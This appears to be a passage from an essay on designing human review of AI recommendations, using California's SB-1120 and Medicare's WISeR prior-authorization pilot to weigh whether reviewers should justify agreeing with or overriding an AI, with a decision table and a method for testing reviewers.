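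An organisation could instead require extra work for whichever outcome does more harm, no matter who proposed it, as Smith proposes for bail. American health insurance rules do something similar when an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, but other staff may approve one. The law also bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). A California State Senate page lists the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, as the bill's sponsor.

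The federal government applies a similar rule in WISeR, a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays private companies to review requests for certain procedures, using tools such as AI. A human clinician must review every denial, but CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, aims to automate approvals wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A clinician therefore has to spend time to agree with an AI's recommendation to deny care, but a recommendation to approve it may need no human review.

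Burdening only agreement with denials takes much less time than burdening every agreement. If an AI recommended denying 200 of 1,000 requests and each review took five minutes, clinicians would spend about 17 hours instead of 83. It also focuses scrutiny on the decisions where a mistake would deprive a patient of care.

WISeR's first year suggests that a required review isn't enough by itself. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) describes letters in which the agency challenged four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and accounts of patient harm. Cohen's organisation, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain the records. Doctors and patients called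 the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

The contractors' pay may be part of the problem. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they can earn a share of the savings when they deny a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. They lose the payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal, and the agency audits their decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy. But the appeal penalty applies only if somebody appeals. A clinician whose employer profits from denials has a reason to confirm them quickly, and the rule doesn't remove that reason.

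Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use of the targeted procedures fell by about 15% to 20% compared with other states in the programme's first six months. These procedures often do little good, so much of the fall may have been beneficial. Every WISeR state requires the clinician's review, so we can't tell from these figures what the review itself contributes.

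Requiring reviewers to justify the harmful outcome also leaves mistakes in the other direction largely unchecked, such as automatic approvals that can lead to unnecessary surgery. It isn't always obvious which outcome is worse, either. A lender can hurt applicants by refusing loans they could have repaid or by granting loans they can't repay. And if clinicians fall behind on reviewing denials, patients who should get care have to wait for it.

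### Choosing where the work goes

The best place for the extra work depends on the reviewers as much as on the AI:

| Extra work for | Makes most sense when |
|---|---|
| Overriding | The AI is clearly more accurate on these cases, reviewers reject too much good advice, and its errors aren't much worse than wrongful overrides |
| Agreeing | Reviewers can tell good advice from bad but accept too much of it, wrong acceptances do much more harm, and the decision can wait |
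| Both | Either choice may need defending later, and somebody reads the reasons |
| The more harmful outcome | One outcome clearly hurts people more, whether the AI or the reviewer proposed it |
| Neither | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, or nobody would read the reasons |

To decide whether reviewers should have to justify overriding the AI or agreeing with it, an organisation needs to know how often its own reviewers reject right and wrong advice. It can test them on cases with known answers, with and without the requirement to justify agreement, and measure how much the requirement raises the rejection rate for wrong advice (x) and for right advice (y). The requirement improves decisions if x/y is greater than the ratio of right to wrong advice from the AI. The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%,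 the required ratio rises from 9 to 49, and a requirement that used to improve decisions could start making them worse.
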